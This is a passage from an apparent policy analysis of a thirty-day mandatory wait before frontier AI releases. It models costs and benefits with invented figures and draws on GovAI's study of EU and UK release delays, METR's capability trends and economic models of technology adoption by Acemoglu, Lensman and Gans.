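Here ln is the natural logarithm. If λpaH is no greater than c, even the first day of waiting costs more than the harm it prevents, so the best wait is zero.

### An invented example

None of the values in the table comes from a real model. With a = 0.5, the first day of waiting prevents $25 million of expected harm and costs $10 million. The daily benefit falls to $10 million after about 18 days, so the best wait is about 18 days long. A thirty-day wait still has a net value of about $88 million, but the last twelve days reduce that value, and the thirtieth day prevents less than $6 million of expected harm.

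With a = 0.1, the first day of waiting prevents only $5 million of harm, so there should be no wait. A 30-day wait would lose $222 million.

| Chance that a finding changes the release (a) | Best wait | Net value of the best wait | Net value of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32 days | +$478 million | +$477 million |
| 0.5 | 18 days | +$117 million | +$88 million |
| 0.3 | 8 days | +$19 million | −$67 million |
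| 0.1 | None | $0 | −$222 million |
| 0 | None | $0 | −$300 million |

If findings never change the release, a thirty-day wait costs $300 million and has no benefit, however good the examiners are. If every finding changes the release, thirty days is almost exactly the right length, but that would require something close to a veto. On these figures, a thirty-day wait breaks even when a, the share of findings that change the release, is about 39%.

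The imaginary statute has a lower net value than the table shows, because its examiners report on day 20. By then they have a 63% chance of having found the flaw, and with a = 0.5 the net value falls from $88 million to $16 million. The ten days for a response are worth their $100 million cost only if they make the developer or the regulator much more likely to act.

Hiring better examiners is a cheaper way to improve the result. If examiners worked twice as fast, the best wait with a = 0.5 would be 16 days and would be worth $239 million, or $122 million more per model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a proposal for mandatory vetting, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $100 million a year and puts its current budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press figure. If the extra money doubled the examiners' speed, the gain on one model would pay for it.

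The values of p and H are much harder to defend. With p at 5%, a country with twenty frontier releases a year should expect about one flaw a year that does $20 billion of irreversible harm. If that seems too pessimistic, lowering p to 1% would make a thirty-day wait lose $222 million, even with a = 0.5. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, on the other hand, gives the same results as the original example. People who agree about everything the examiners do can therefore disagree about whether the wait is worthwhile, because they assume different values of p and H.

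### What the formula omits

The largest omission is probably deterrence. A developer that expects hostile examiners may fix weaknesses before it submits a safety case, and the examiners then find nothing. HSE suspected that its reviews had this effect on offshore operators but could not measure it. In the example with a = 0.1, the wait would break even if deterrence reduced the share of accepted models with a serious flaw from 5% to about 3.8%. This improvement is modest, but a developer has little reason to make it if it knows that findings rarely change a release. The wait might also make the regulator less careful, because it would expect someone else to catch its mistakes.

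The formula also assumes that examiners would find any flaw given enough time. Testers of real models have found some weaknesses within hours and missed others. If half of all serious flaws appear only after millions of people use a model, the best wait with a = 0.5 falls from 18 days to between four and five, and a 30-day wait loses $106 million.

False alarms add to the cost. If examiners wrongly delayed one harmless model in ten by two weeks, the average cost per model would rise by $14 million. But a finding about one model may help examiners test the next, and the formula omits this benefit.

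### What users and developers lose

A daily cost of $10 million is the same as ten million people each losing a dollar a day. Whether that is realistic depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, since customers can keep using the old one during the wait.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how AI affects the company's own research, suggests how much researchers there value frontier coding agents. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of the agents a day in October, at list prices.

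These figures greatly overstate how much users would lose from a wait, because OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users and a wait would still leave everyone with last month's agents. A better measure, from the same update, is the estimated success rate of agents working alone on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. It rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, or about three percentage points a month. A customer who received every improvement thirty days late would therefore have agents that failed on roughly three more of these tasks in every hundred. OpenAI's own researchers would not face this delay, because a wait does not restrict internal use.

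The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of the cost to society. Some customers will buy the model a month later. Others will buy from a competitor, which hurts the developer but may leave the customer nearly as well off. Developers care about both delayed and lost sales, which helps explain why some companies wanted 14 days instead of the 90 in the White House's May draft. At $10 million a day, the 76-day difference would be worth $760 million per model, though the companies have not published their own estimate.

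A wait also delays tools that protect people, but a legislature can reduce this part of the cost most easily. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to each model. If early access cut the net daily cost in the example to $5 million, the best wait would rise from 18 days to 32 with a = 0.5 and stay at zero with a = 0.1.

### Rivals and smaller firms

If two developers in the same country must both wait a month before launching, neither gains on the other. A foreign developer not subject to the law gains a month on both. It can also learn from the published acceptance what a competitor is about to sell and when, which may help it.

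Competition also affects how much harm a wait can prevent. According to PYMNTS, in November 2026 OpenAI began openly selling models with hacking abilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. Delaying one model does little to stop an attacker who can buy or download a similar one elsewhere. H should include only the harm that the delayed model would add, so it shrinks as competitors, including foreign developers of open-weight models, catch up.

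Waiting is easier for a large company than for a small one. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million a month and has no other product. A thirty-day wait means it must raise another $5 million before it earns anything, and investors may want a larger share of the company in return. An established developer probably loses more money in total, but it can keep selling its previous model, so the wait does not threaten its survival.

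Unequal access to the rules makes this worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework. The administration had previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have read the rules can prepare their tests months ahead, but others may find out during the review that they need different tests.

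A statutory wait with a published length would remove that advantage but not the cost of waiting. A legislature could offer exemptions, and it would be safer to base them on what a model can do than on the size of its developer, because a dangerous flaw does as much harm in a small company's model as in a large one's. Few start-ups train frontier models, so most would never face the wait.

### Late releases in Europe

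*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, provides the best evidence on how often regulation makes developers hold models back. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI compared each model's release in the EU and the UK with its release in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

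| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest reported delay for the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | None |

The 71-day delay affected Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked as the most capable model. European developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface as soon as Americans could, so companies could build products on it while the public waited for the app. A thirty-day waiting period that blocked both the app and the programming interface would be shorter but could cost businesses more.

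GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models.

The EU and the UK have broadly the same data protection law, so the law's wording cannot explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI blames stricter enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, reaches a similar conclusion from Meta's experience. The UK quickly decided that the company could train its models, while EU authorities gave conflicting interpretations. This is mildly encouraging for a fixed waiting period, because a developer can plan for a known thirty-day wait but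 may stay out of the market if it cannot tell what the regulator will accept.

The study reveals little about AI safety rules. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned their finding might not last.

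The data have other limits. Companies do not always explain a delay publicly, and a company that blames regulation may be hiding an unfinished product. The percentages give minor and major releases equal weight. The data cover four American developers, for whom Europe is an additional market, so they do not show the effect of a wait in a developer's home country. GovAI also did not estimate what Europeans lost because of the delays, or whether the extra time protected anyone.

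Delays became less common over the period, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. But some models went only to selected organisations, and in June US export controls cut off access to Anthropic's models. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

### Thirty days at the current pace

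METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by about 21% in thirty days. The best public models have time horizons of about 27 hours, so customers who were always thirty days behind would have a model with a time horizon of about 22 hours.

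Opponents of a wait can fairly say that customers now lose more with each day of delay than they used to. Understanding AI, a newsletter, once projected that progress would double every six or seven months. At that pace, 21% growth took seven or eight weeks. If a statute fixes the wait at thirty days, customers therefore lose more each time progress speeds up.

Supporters can use the same trend to argue that each new model has more untested abilities. If the regulator wrote its tests a year ago, it designed them for models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long. A model that can work alone for a few days can do things that a model limited to an hour cannot, such as breaking into a network and covering its tracks.

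Both readings can be right, and their effects in the formula partly cancel out. If the expected harm and the daily cost both double, the best wait is still 18 days, though more money is at stake. The best wait changes if one grows faster than the other or if models become harder to examine.

Harder examinations do not necessarily call for a longer wait. If the daily detection rate in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the best wait with a = 0.5 falls from 18 days to about 14, because examiners find too little each day to justify waiting longer. AI tools may not raise the detection rate soon, because people still have to invent the tests, even if AI can run them quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

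The doubling time is fairly reliable but depends on the tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that revising its set of tasks shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At 89 days, a month's progress would be 26%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two, so the 27-hour figure is less certain than the 21%.

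A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real use. OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, most customers lose less from a month's delay than the 21% figure suggests, though those whose work is easy to check, such as programmers, could still lose a lot.

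Progress inside a company may also be ahead of what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The faster models improve, the further customers would fall behind the developer's own staff during a wait.

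### Learning before adoption or through it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a similar problem on a much longer timescale in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. An industry should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

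The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later. If the possible damage is large, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong and a short delay loses only a small share of the long-run value of fast-growing benefits. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement favours quicker adoption.

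In one numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would occur after twenty years on average. They also assume that half the industries using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost sixty if it grows by 3.8%. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

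This supports caution, but not leaving a model idle for thirty days. Under the same assumptions, thirty days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 19.9%, so almost all the value of a short wait has to come from people actively looking for flaws. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is also better to delay the riskiest uses for longer than to delay every use equally. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries may adopt a technology freely while high-risk ones wait until it has proved reasonably safe. An AI law could let a model write advertisements on day 1 and keep it out of power stations for months, although that would not stop a criminal from using it.

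*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) objects that this argument for delay assumes society can learn about harms without using the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". If harms appear only in real use, society learns nothing about them by waiting, and it can be better to adopt the technology sooner and withdraw it if harms appear.

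A simple version of his model has two periods. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4, and that a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 as much as one in the first. Using the system in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. But if full use reveals whether the system is harmful, society can stop before the second period or continue safely. The option to continue adds 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, so adopting the system at once is worth 0.43 overall. If society waits, it avoids the initial expected loss but doesn't learn whether the system is harmful.

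Gans compares how the chance to learn changes early adoption in four situations. Before learning anything, an optimistic planner expects the benefits to exceed the harms, and a pessimistic one expects the opposite.

| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

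A regulator that has just accepted a safety case is presumably an optimist in this sense. The table then supports a wait mainly when release is irreversible, as with published weights. For a model on the developer's own servers, it favours a quick release if the flaw can be found only through use. However, Gans assumes that society notices the harm and can stop it before the next period, and a model that helps someone release a pathogen may do all its damage in the first period.

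Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and that faster adoption could be best if other rules prevented misuse. Gans accepts that laboratory tests suit products whose behaviour stays the same in use, but thinks they work less well when people change their behaviour in response. In a week, examiners can test whether a model writes working attack code, but they would learn little about how it affects students' motivation.

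*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. A waiting period could include one. If 10,000 volunteers each held ten conversations a day with the model for thirty days, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would probably appear about three times. Attackers would not volunteer, so the trial could not replace tests of the safeguards.
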